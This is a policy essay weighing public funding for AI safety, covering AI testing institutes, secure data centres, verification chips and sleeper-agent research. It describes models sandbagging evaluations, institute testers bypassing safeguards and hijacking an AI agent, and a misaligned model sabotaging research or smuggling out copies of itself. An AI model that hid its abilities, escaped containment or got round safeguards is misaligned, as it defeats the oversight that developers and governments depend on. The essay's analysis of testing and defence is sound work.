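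### Capability research on the same machines

A public computer can also help people build stronger AI. Kindratenko welcomed DeltaAI partly because it would support "the development and training of novel models".

Choosing projects by subject only partly solves the problem. The NAIRR pilot's first call asked for work on safety but listed improvements in accuracy among its examples. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program ruled out such projects, and the same rule would have helped here. The UK's Alignment Project uses a simpler safeguard by giving computing credits to teams whose research it has already vetted.

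NDIF's design also makes it a poor place to build a stronger model, because users can change a model during an experiment and train small additions to it but cannot alter the shared copy. They could still discover something that makes models more capable, or a weakness that somebody else exploits. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge the second danger, but NDIF probably adds little to it, since anyone with enough chips can download the same models and look for weaknesses in private.

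The small size of the public machines is perhaps the most reassuring point. A few thousand chips shared among hundreds of projects will not noticeably speed up companies that train on far more, but they could substantially help interpretability researchers, who might otherwise have none.

### How long the equipment lasts

British officials value a road's benefits over 60 years, but an AI chip may be badly out of date after five. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent, a benefit of £1 a year is worth £24.95 today if it lasts 60 years and £4.52 if it lasts five. A computer that costs as much as a road must therefore produce about five and a half times the benefit each year to match the road's benefit-cost ratio.

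The models go out of date even faster. In June 2026, the largest Llama on NDIF's home page was almost two years old, and DeepSeek R1 was about a year and a half old. NDIF can replace them with newer open models, and NDIF (2025) invited researchers to apply to test many new ones. But memory limits what it can load. Bau Lab gives a trillion-parameter model as an example of what NDIF should handle. At the same precision as Llama 405B, that model would need about two terabytes, nearly twice what NDIF's H200s hold. Developers can compress a model to fit, but then researchers are studying a slightly different model.

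NNsight should outlast the chips, because researchers can use it with new models and on other machines, as the European group did. NSF could therefore keep benefiting from the software even if it had to replace the hardware every few years. Governments often find it easier to announce a new machine than to pay for its upkeep, which here includes replacing most of the hardware.

Usage figures are also less informative for shared computing than for a road, because a shorter journey is a benefit in itself, while an hour of chip time is only an input to research. NDIF already asks researchers to email when they publish so it can track its impact. It could also ask whether they could have done the experiment elsewhere.

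## Public testing institutes: Britain's AISI and America's CAISSI

Researchers cannot study closed models like Claude through NDIF, but AI companies let some government employees test them, often before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which also runs the Alignment Project, employs researchers to do this. The much smaller Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called CAISI until recently, does the same in America. The two institutes give their governments test results that don't come from the company selling the model, and advisers who can judge the company's claims. Britain has just promised AISI a large increase in funding, while CAISSI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

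### What AISI's researchers do

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* says it tests the most powerful AI models before release. Its testers look for abilities that would help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and they try to get round the safeguards that companies add. Its alignment researchers work on theory, including debate, and advise the teams that the Alignment Project funds.

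Testing and alignment research overlap, because a test is of little use if a model can hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 AISI staff studied sandbagging with a game between two teams. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks, and the other team could not reliably identify which ones were sandbagging. Reading the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Training a model on a single correct answer restored its full ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been.

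The result was discouraging, but anyone who relies on such tests needs to know about it. AISI also provides a public good by giving away Inspect, its software for running tests.

### One test from access to publication

In autumn 2024 Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart early access to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes tested the model's knowledge of biology, its ability to hack and to write software, and its safeguards.

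To measure hacking ability, AISI gave the model puzzles in which it had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The model solved 36 per cent of the puzzles set at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, compared with 29 per cent for the best earlier model tested. To test the safeguards, the institutes tried to make the model answer requests it was supposed to refuse. Publicly known tricks worked in most cases.

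Anthropic released the model on 22 October and the institutes published their findings on 19 November. Customers could therefore use the model for four weeks before they could read that its safeguards were easy to get round. Neither institute had the power to delay the release, and Anthropic had no legal duty to act on the findings that public money had paid for.

*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) points out that American federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards. The AI institutes run similar tests and have sometimes published the data, but they cannot require a company to meet a standard.

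### AISI's budget and staff

The British government pledged £240 million to AISI in its 2025 Spending Review, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That implies AISI's budget is roughly $80 million (about £60 million) a year, so £240 million would last about four years.

In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover, but the same package included £23 million over three years for an institute studying AI's economic effects. If AISI also spends its £120 million over three years, its budget will rise by about two-thirds.

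The Treasury did not set aside a share for alignment research either, so testing could easily absorb the whole increase. Companies keep releasing models, and testing has to fit their release dates, while theoretical research can always wait another month. Even a tenth of AISI's new money would give alignment £12 million, a little under half of what the Alignment Project had to spend.

AISI received less than a third of the money for AI security in the Budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, puts the total at more than £415 million, including £165 million to protect against biological threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

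AISI has to compete for staff with the companies it tests. Its recruitment notices in 2025 offered technical staff up to about £145,000 a year, which is very high for the civil service. But in estimating company spending, McAleese assumed a typical salary of about $300,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, excluding shares. AISI can offer other attractions, such as the chance to test several companies' models and advise ministers.

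Many people who can do this work have come from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, worked at OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in early 2026, came instead from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where he was chief AI officer, according to the *AI Security Institute* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

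Staff also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Others are likely to join new testing organisations, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are now promoting independent firms to check their companies' safety practices. A tester who moves to one of these firms may do just as much to make AI safe, but the government loses an adviser and has to train another. Any appraisal of AISI should treat some of its pay bill as the cost of training people for the rest of the field.

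### The American centre

President Biden's administration set up the American centre as the AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's administration has renamed it twice. The centre is part of NIST, the standards agency that scored the detectors in TrojAI.

The centre's budget is small. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, describes $10 million of NIST's $55 million for AI as allocated to the centre. But for fiscal 2026 Congress agreed to "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, so the $10 million was a maximum. At the $600,000 per person that McAleese assumed for AI companies, $10 million would pay for about 17 people. Government salaries are lower, so the centre can employ more,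 but it would still be a small team to test the work of several of the richest companies in the world.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. A new director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

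In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that technology companies dislike. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

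The second view has some merit. A testing centre can hardly change decisions if nobody with power reads its results, and AISI is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. But AISI, unlike CAISSI, has kept publishing. If CAISSI sent its findings to the White House and also released them on a fixed timetable, outsiders could see whether officials had ignored a warning. Without publication, outsiders cannot tell whether the centre found nothing, found something and kept quiet, or never ran the test.

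Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a report on how to get round a model's safeguards against biological weapons would help people trying to make them. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating AI safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and that this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A centre could usually avoid revealing dangerous details by publishing a test's result without the method.

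### Congress and the centre's future

The centre exists because successive administrations have wanted it, and a future one could close it. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

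The sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million, which would be more than AISI's present budget, then withdrew the amendment. He also proposed removing a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, and withdrew that too. Obernolte acknowledged that nobody could yet say how much money the centre needed. The committee was choosing between $20 million and $100 million without an estimate of what either would achieve, whereas the Highways Agency could say what £83 million would buy on the A21.

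One way to estimate the centre's budget is to start with the tests it would run. If it wanted to examine 12 major models a year, and each took ten specialists three months, it would need 30 specialists for testing alone. Committee members could then debate the number of models or the length of a test, which they can judge much better than a budget total.

The bill has to pass both chambers before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, or its supporters will have to start again. Obernolte has also included the centre in a broader draft law with the Democrat Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. That draft would override many state laws on AI, so a centre that the committee supported unanimously could become part of a much more bitter dispute. Democrats won control of both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and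 colleagues, 2026) reports that it is unclear what they will do about AI, and that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

The spending bills for fiscal 2027 are also unfinished. The Senate's draft would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary that does not mention the centre. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents NIST's AI research mainly as a way to make America more competitive. The draft bill is dated 12 November. Five days later the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had still not said when members would debate its spending bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space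 Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Until 11 December, federal agencies were running on temporary funding, which normally continues the previous year's spending. For the centre, that means up to $10 million.

### What counts as a return

By the same break-even calculation used for the Alignment Project, AISI's extra £120 million would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the UK by about 7 in ten million. Nobody could check whether it had done that either, but officials can count the particular faults that testers find and companies can fix.

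In July 2025 OpenAI gave the American centre early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a customer's behalf. The centre's staff learned how the system worked and kept testing it after its release. They found two security flaws that looked harmless at first because OpenAI's other protections seemed to stop anyone from using them. But the staff could combine the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent to take over the computer it was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Meanwhile, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

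An economist would ask how long the flaws would have lasted otherwise, since OpenAI's own staff or another tester might have found them. Suppose that while a flaw exists, there is a 2 per cent chance each week that criminals find it and do £50 million of damage. If the institute finds it four weeks before anyone else would have, the benefit is:

$$4 \times 0.02 \times £50\text{ million} = £4\text{ million}$$

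With these invented numbers, AISI would need to find 15 such flaws a year to cover a £60 million budget. It might manage that, but the answer depends on the assumed four weeks, and neither the institute nor the company can observe how long a flaw would have lasted if nobody had reported it. Companies could help by recording which reported flaws their own staff already knew about.

The number of flaws found is also a poor target. If testers find only two in a new model, the model may be unusually secure, or the testers may have had too little time. An institute that wanted a high count could report dozens of trivial flaws and miss a serious one.

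The effort needed to break a model's safeguards is probably a better measure, because a criminal would have to make that effort too. In December 2025 AISI reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The company that built the safeguards deserves most of the credit for the improvement, although AISI's reports may have contributed.

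Agents that take many steps are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may give the agent full marks even though it made a serious mistake along the way. Reading every step takes far more time, so the institutes could easily end up testing more models while learning less about each one.

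The other possible return is a better decision. A company might delay a release because of a test, or a minister might see that a proposed law would not address the real danger. One such decision could be worth more than all the flaws an institute finds in a year. But the institute's influence is much harder to prove, because companies rarely say that an outside test changed their minds, and ministers have many advisers.

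AISI could make its influence easier to judge by recording, before each release, what it expects the model to do and what it has advised the company to change. Britain's new agentic security unit could then check those forecasts whenever it investigates an incident, which would be the nearest equivalent to the five-year evaluation of the A21. If AISI had tested the agent and missed the behaviour, its testers would learn something about their methods. If AISI had warned the company, ministers would know that the problem was not a lack of testing.

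### Testing with the companies' permission

Both institutes depend on companies for access to models before release. A company can offer too little time, withhold the version without safeguards, or refuse altogether. An institute that publishes harsh findings might get less access next time, which gives its staff a reason to soften them even if nobody tells them to. OpenAI also contributes to the Alignment Project, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. Each arrangement may be worthwhile, but together they give the British government more to lose from a dispute with the companies.

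Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that, for now, the institutes would otherwise get no early access at all. They can also point out that Anthropic kept working with the institutes after they published an embarrassing finding about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. Companies benefit from good testers, who find faults before criminals do. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, and techUK lobbied for AISI's funding increase.

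The companies' support is somewhat reassuring, but it could also mean that they find voluntary testing comfortable. They benefit when an institute finds a flaw they can fix in a day. A company has the strongest reason to refuse a test when it expects a finding that would delay a major product by six months, and there is little evidence so far about what would happen then.

Institutes can do some of their work without a developer's permission, because anyone can test a model after its release, and researchers can examine an open-weight model in as much detail as they like. In the spending deal for 2026, Congress told NIST to evaluate both American and Chinese AI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. An institute doesn't risk losing early access when it criticises a Chinese model that it downloaded, so it is more impressive when the American centre publishes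 bad news about an American one.

Private testers could take over part of the job, and the White House accord commits companies to admitting outside assessors. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, told the Associated Press that this leaves the role of government testers unclear. But companies can limit what private testers see and can stop using them, so private testers depend on the companies at least as much as the institutes do. Government testers also have a clear job in the areas where the harm could be greatest, because they can use secret information about weapons and foreign hackers that a company or private assessor may not be allowed to see.

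A law requiring access would remove much of the institutes' dependence on companies, though companies would still know their own models better than any inspector and could make a test slow or uninformative. Until then, both governments could publish a short record for every major model, giving the date their testers received it, which versions they could use and whether they finished before the release. This would cost almost nothing and would show the public which companies had refused a test.

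## Proposed building projects: secure data centres and verification hardware

Some of the largest proposals connected with alignment are for things that contractors could build, as they would a road like the A21. One is a data centre secure enough to keep an AI model away from a hostile government's spies. Another is a chip that could prove what its owner was using it for. Officials could check fairly easily that either was finished, but would struggle to measure how many disasters it had prevented.

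Secure data centres and verification hardware are security projects, but alignment depends on them. A developer may spend years training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief who copies the model could train the refusals away. A spy who can alter a model could plant behaviour that its developer never intended. Verification chips could help governments keep an agreement to slow AI development, which would give alignment researchers more time. A third proposal, for research on finding hidden behaviour in models, is much closer to alignment itself. All three proposals come from *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of essays that the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, launched in August 2025.

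### Five levels of security

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, needs little more than computing power to run it without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It then defined five levels of security according to which attackers each should stop.

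| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, and security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for anyone using the weights, and two independent layers of security |
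| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, and eight layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre works because model weights are so much bigger than text. A link limited to 100 kilobytes a second can still send about 16,000 words of text each second, but a thief would need 94 days to copy the 810 gigabytes of Llama 405B through it. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to ordinary work.

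At SL5, the weights stay on the isolated network except when the model is serving customers. Guards supervise everyone who enters, and the company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable supplier. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

The experts also disagreed about whether SL5 was needed or would work. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If either group is right, a government that pays for SL5 will waste a lot of money.

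Engineers have since begun to work out the details. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, published a first draft of a standard in March 2026, with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It calls for equipment shielded against leaking radio signals, a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone, and chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet this last requirement because they rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection, and commercial chipmakers don't design their security to withstand physical attack.

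The draft also treats a misaligned model like a disloyal employee, because the model might sabotage research or smuggle out a copy of itself. Thiergart and colleagues leave specific defences against this to a later version, but the isolated network should already help. OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a network with no outside connection. To that extent, an SL5 data centre would also help with AI control.

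### The proposed sprint

Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the American government prepare to build such data centres, with the White House coordinating the work across agencies for two to three years. The aim is to have the tools ready in case the country needs them, without forcing companies to use them immediately.

The plan that IFP published has three stages for building secure data centres. Officials would first study whether they could convert existing sites, what a new site would need and what legal powers they had. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then pay for small pilot sites that run trained models but don't train new ones. These could serve government users and, in an emergency, hold a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of "tens of billions"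 of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

Other agencies would improve the software, chips and staff vetting. Every three months, hackers from the National Security Agency, the military and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them, using methods that commercial testers cannot copy.

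Companies already have a good reason to protect their models, but probably not to this standard. Nevo points out that a foreign government could plant a backdoor for use in a war without hurting the company's profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't, and a company whose model is stolen still has the original. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Newer models presumably cost more, but a company seems unlikely to spend tens of billions to protect one.

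Much of the money for a secure data centre would pay for chips and power, which companies would buy anyway. Suppose a secure site costs $30 billion and an ordinary one of the same size costs $24 billion. Rent from companies using the site could cover the $24 billion, so the public would pay only the $6 billion for extra security. If that security cut the chance of a hostile state stealing a dangerous model by 10 percentage points, the public spending would break even if a theft would do $60 billion of harm. These figures are invented, and a feasibility study should produce real ones before anyone commits to building.

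Inspectors could check the shielding, locks and software, and government hackers could try to break in, but a failed attempt would show only that their own methods did not work. Police learn about a crash on the A21 soon after it happens, whereas a theft of model weights could go unnoticed for years. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go undetected for that long. The absence of known thefts would therefore not show that a site was secure.

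A secure building also protects weights better than it protects ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that an employee can give away some valuable techniques in a brief conversation. A foreign laboratory that learned how to train a similar model would not need to steal the weights, though it would still need its own computing power.

### Sites and standards so far

The US government has begun to offer its own land for AI data centres. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, chose the company Amentum to negotiate a lease at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Amentum would develop a 1-gigawatt AI data centre there, with its own power supply (NNSA, 2026). A nuclear site is a sensible place to start because it already has guards and controlled entrances. But SL5 also requires special chips,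 vetted staff and an isolated network, which the site would not provide.

The SL5 Task Force is doing some of the preparation that Nevo wanted from the government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's planned results include prototypes of new security measures and proposals for research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA. The task force wants American companies to be able to reach SL5 within months of deciding to.

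A government could also promise to buy a secure system if somebody builds one that meets its standard. The Federation of American Scientists recommends such advance market commitments for securing the large groups of chips used in AI training. The public would pay nothing for a system that failed, but the government would have to define success precisely in advance. A precise definition is realistic for shielding or a limit on outgoing data, but much harder for security against the most capable states.

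### How a chip could prove what it did

Suppose two countries agree that neither will train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Either could gain an advantage by cheating, and neither will let the other's inspectors read its models or data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that verification could reassure each side that it won't fall behind by keeping the agreement. Companies also risk falling behind if they hold back while competitors don't, which is partly why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

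Ammann and Dalrymple, who have both directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, propose building this reassurance into the hardware in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*. Each AI chip would have a small "guarantee processor", inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor would hold a secret key that never leaves it, and would sit on the path data takes into and out of the AI chip so that it could monitor the chip's work.

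To enforce the agreement between the two countries, each processor could count its chip's operations and sign a monthly total with its key. An inspector could check that the signature was genuine and learn the total without seeing the model or its training data. If someone opened the enclosure to steal the key, the processor would erase it and disable the chip.

Developers could use the same method to certify a safety test. The processor would calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, run the test, and sign the fingerprint together with the result. Customers could then check whether the model they were using had the same fingerprint. At present, outsiders can't be very confident that a company released the model that passed the test.

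The operation count has two weaknesses. Answering customers' questions also takes a huge number of operations, so the processor would have to distinguish this from training. The count also covers only chips that have the processor. About 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month. A country that hid 10,000 equally fast chips without the processor could do the same in about ten months. Inspectors would therefore need to know where chips went after leaving the factory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centres.

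### What exists and what a prototype would cost

Several of the parts already exist. Digital signatures are routine, and some AI chips can encrypt data while they work on it. Software alone can also prove some claims using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ammann and Dalrymple think these proofs still require far too much computation for large AI models.

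The enclosure is probably the hardest part to build. It would have to protect a verification chip from the government that owns it, which could take hundreds of chips apart over several years to find a weakness. A bank card, by comparison, only has to resist a thief until its owner can cancel it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes today's hardware security as arguably not robust enough for verification chips.

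A government also has to trust a chip that its rival may have designed. Publishing the design would help, but the government would still have to check that the factory had followed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends up to six overlapping layers of verification. For example, sensors outside the chip could estimate how much work it was doing, in case one side had rigged the chip's own counter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could eventually visit large data centres to look for tampering.

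The essay on IFP's website estimates that a three-year programme would need about $30 million to produce a mature prototype and show it working in realistic conditions. That is a little less than the funding for the UK's Alignment Project, and roughly a thousandth of what an SL5 site might cost. The estimate does not include turning the prototype into a commercial product or adding it to millions of chips, which would cost far more.

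Ammann and Dalrymple argue that no company has the mix of skills, money and incentives to build this hardware alone. They compare it to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove their cars' mileage. The comparison partly undermines their case for public money, because carmakers fitted odometers without a government research programme. Companies may well pay for chips that protect their own secrets or reassure customers. They have much less reason to pay for a chip that could prove to a foreign government that they had obeyed a treaty, so public money would make the most difference there.

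A government could test the finished prototype by publishing its design and offering a large reward to anyone who extracted a key. This would be a much clearer test than asking whether a paper had advanced alignment. The hardware's benefit would still depend on whether countries made an agreement, and whether they would have made one without the chips. If they made no agreement, the hardware might still protect companies from theft, but taxpayers would have paid for something that companies could reasonably have bought themselves.

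### Looking for hidden behaviour

Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a research programme rather than a building or a device, starting with a $250 million pilot run by a new AI Security Office. A sleeper agent is a model with a trojan like those in TrojAI. One group of researchers would try to plant hidden behaviour in AI companies' models, for example by adding malicious files to the training data. A second group would develop ways to prevent or detect this. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a multi-year programme costing billions.

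Miyazono considers TrojAI too small and too distant from the companies that build frontier models. The second criticism is fair, because TrojAI's largest language models were tiny by comparison. But Miyazono goes too far in claiming there are no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating the attack. TrojAI's detectors often worked on its test models. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a video script written mainly by John Burden, describes how Anthropic detected its own sleeper agents with a simple interpretability technique. Neither result shows that the methods would find a trojan planted by a skilled spy.

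Companies would probably pay for some of this research, since a sabotaged model could ruin their reputations. They are less likely to share their best detectors or invite government hackers to poison their training data. A public programme could do both and give every company the same tools.

It would be much harder to tell when the work was finished, because nobody can confirm that a model has no hidden behaviour in the way an inspector can confirm that a room has shielding. Under IFP's published plan, the pilot would count as a success if it produced good studies, effective attacks and a valuable exercise, so the office could declare success without detecting a single sleeper agent. The office should also report how many planted behaviours the defenders found without being told where to look, and how many clean models they wrongly flagged.

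AI Forge has since taken up part of this problem through its research challenge on tampered training data. IFP says that many of the 16 original Launch Sequence proposals have gained traction, but its first example is X-Labs, NSF's independent science teams. In January 2026 IFP offered to introduce people with new proposals to philanthropic funders and help them find project leaders. A foundation could realistically pay for a $30 million chip prototype, but it could not easily pay for an SL5 site and has no power to send government hackers to test the site's security.

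### Subsidies and state control

A government that built secure data centres would be helping some of the richest companies in the world protect their trade secrets. It could avoid much of the subsidy by charging rent, or by requiring companies to meet a security standard at their own expense. Public money would then be best spent on things that companies cannot buy. For example, Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough for SL5, and only a government can share its hackers' secret methods with the people testing a site.

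A more serious objection is that these projects could give the state too much control over computing. A chip that can report a large training run could also block it. Ammann and Dalrymple say their hardware could stop anyone without a licence from training a model above a set size, and could apply different rules depending on the chip's location. They want it to replace intrusive surveillance, and a signed total reveals much less than a full inspection. But a government that controlled the chip's updates could use them against a political opponent or a foreign customer. A safer design would only report training runs, and would require several independent bodies to approve any change to its rules.

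Government-owned data centres raise a similar concern, because officials could decide which companies could use them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what might happen if the US government took direct control of developing AI as capable as people. The president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to reserve computing power for the project, although experts dispute how far the law goes. Owning the most secure sites would presumably make such a takeover easier. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board with the legal power to stop the project, and protected ways for staff to object. Similar safeguards would be useful for an SL5 site, even if private companies kept control of their models.

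### Building for future models

Secure sites and chips take years to develop, and AI may change before they are ready. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues think companies will need SL5 most when AI can do most AI research by itself, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a special effort, AI of this kind will probably arrive before SL5 does.

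Verification hardware has a worse timing problem. Companies are buying huge numbers of chips now, and those chips will not contain the verification processor because its design is unfinished. If the $30 million programme started in early 2027, it would have a prototype by about 2030, and manufacturers would need longer to put it into their products. An agreement made before then would have to rely on inspectors, sensors and records of chip sales.

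An SL5 site could also be less useful to a company that wants to train one model across several sites. The draft standard keeps each copy of the weights in one building and limits how quickly data can leave, but the sites might need to exchange updates as large as the model itself. At 100 kilobytes a second, a single exchange for Llama 405B would take 94 days, as long as stealing the model would. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff might carry encrypted drives between sites once a day, but admit that training this way may be impossible.

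Some of the investment would last much longer than the chips. Walls, shielding and power lines can serve several generations of hardware, and trained guards and inspectors can move to a new site. A government could therefore prepare a site and run a small pilot before ordering the chips for a full-scale version. It would lose relatively little if the plans changed, and it would be years closer to a secure data centre if it needed one.

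## Proposals for a fund of billions: whether more money would buy more alignment

A government can build a bigger data centre by ordering more chips and concrete, but alignment research depends on a fairly small number of experienced people. Ten times the money might therefore not buy ten times the research. Several writers have still proposed spending billions on it. No government has tried their plans, but in 2026 a foundation made a grant large enough to show how quickly one organisation can grow, and Anthropic tested whether AI agents could do some of the research.

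### Three large proposals

The Global Alignment Fund would get 1 per cent of the public research budgets of 11 countries, including the US, the UK, Germany, India and Japan. Fox expected this to increase world spending on alignment almost tenfold. He put the countries' combined GDP at about $60 trillion and assumed that they spend between 0.65 per cent (India) and 4.93 per cent (South Korea) of GDP on research, with governments paying about a fifth. He gave no average, but 3 per cent fits his result:

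$$\$60\text{ trillion} \times 3\% \times 20\% \times 1\% = \$3.6\text{ billion a year}$$

That $3.6 billion is nine times the $400 million he thought the world was spending. If the average were 2 per cent, the fund would get $2.4 billion, six times his estimate. The increase would be smaller today, because philanthropists alone now give more than $400 million, but $3.6 billion is still roughly two to four times what they are likely to give in 2026. At the same rates, Britain would pay about £180 million a year, almost seven times the total for the Alignment Project.

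Fox thinks governments could agree on a fund more easily than on regulation, because nobody wants engineered pandemics or attacks on power grids. Countries without frontier models might join in return for access to them. He also argues that a failed fund would be useful, since politicians would learn that alignment was very hard or impossible. That seems too optimistic, because the fund might also fail if officials chose poor projects, and politicians would struggle to tell which was the cause.

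In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond proposed a much more direct role for the American government. It would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work together on safety under federal officials. Companies could continue low-risk work, but to build models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans and accept outside audits. They could do the riskiest training only in government data centres isolated from other networks. Academics could study the inside of large models, and the government would fund research through competitions, DARPA-style programmes and temporary organisations, each set up to solve one problem.

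Hammond noted that the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, while GPT-4 cost at most $200 million to train. He thought that with several billion dollars, the government could train models far beyond what companies could justify commercially and see dangerous behaviour years before it reached customers. A few billion would no longer put a government so far ahead, because investment in AI infrastructure is expected to reach about $769 billion in 2026. Even if the plan worked, it would be risky, because the government would be deliberately building the world's most capable models. Hammond accepts this risk because he would rather encounter a hostile AI under controlled conditions, but nobody has shown that the controls would work. His idea of giving academics access to large models remains more relevant, because NDIF still cannot host closed ones.

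The most expensive proposal is a European one, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, with a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. It is modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which lets countries share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. The new laboratory's core mission would be to make AI trustworthy, and it would pursue several lines of research at once. *Building CERN for AI*, from the same think tank, sets out how to run it using an adapted version of the programme manager model.

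However, most of this money would not fund alignment research. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* puts the cost of a world-class AI developer at the same €30 billion to €35 billion, or a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. If a tenth of the developer's budget went to alignment, researchers would get a little over €1 billion a year, which is close to what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Europe would spend the rest on computing, staff and models, and become another competitor in the race that alignment researchers worry about.

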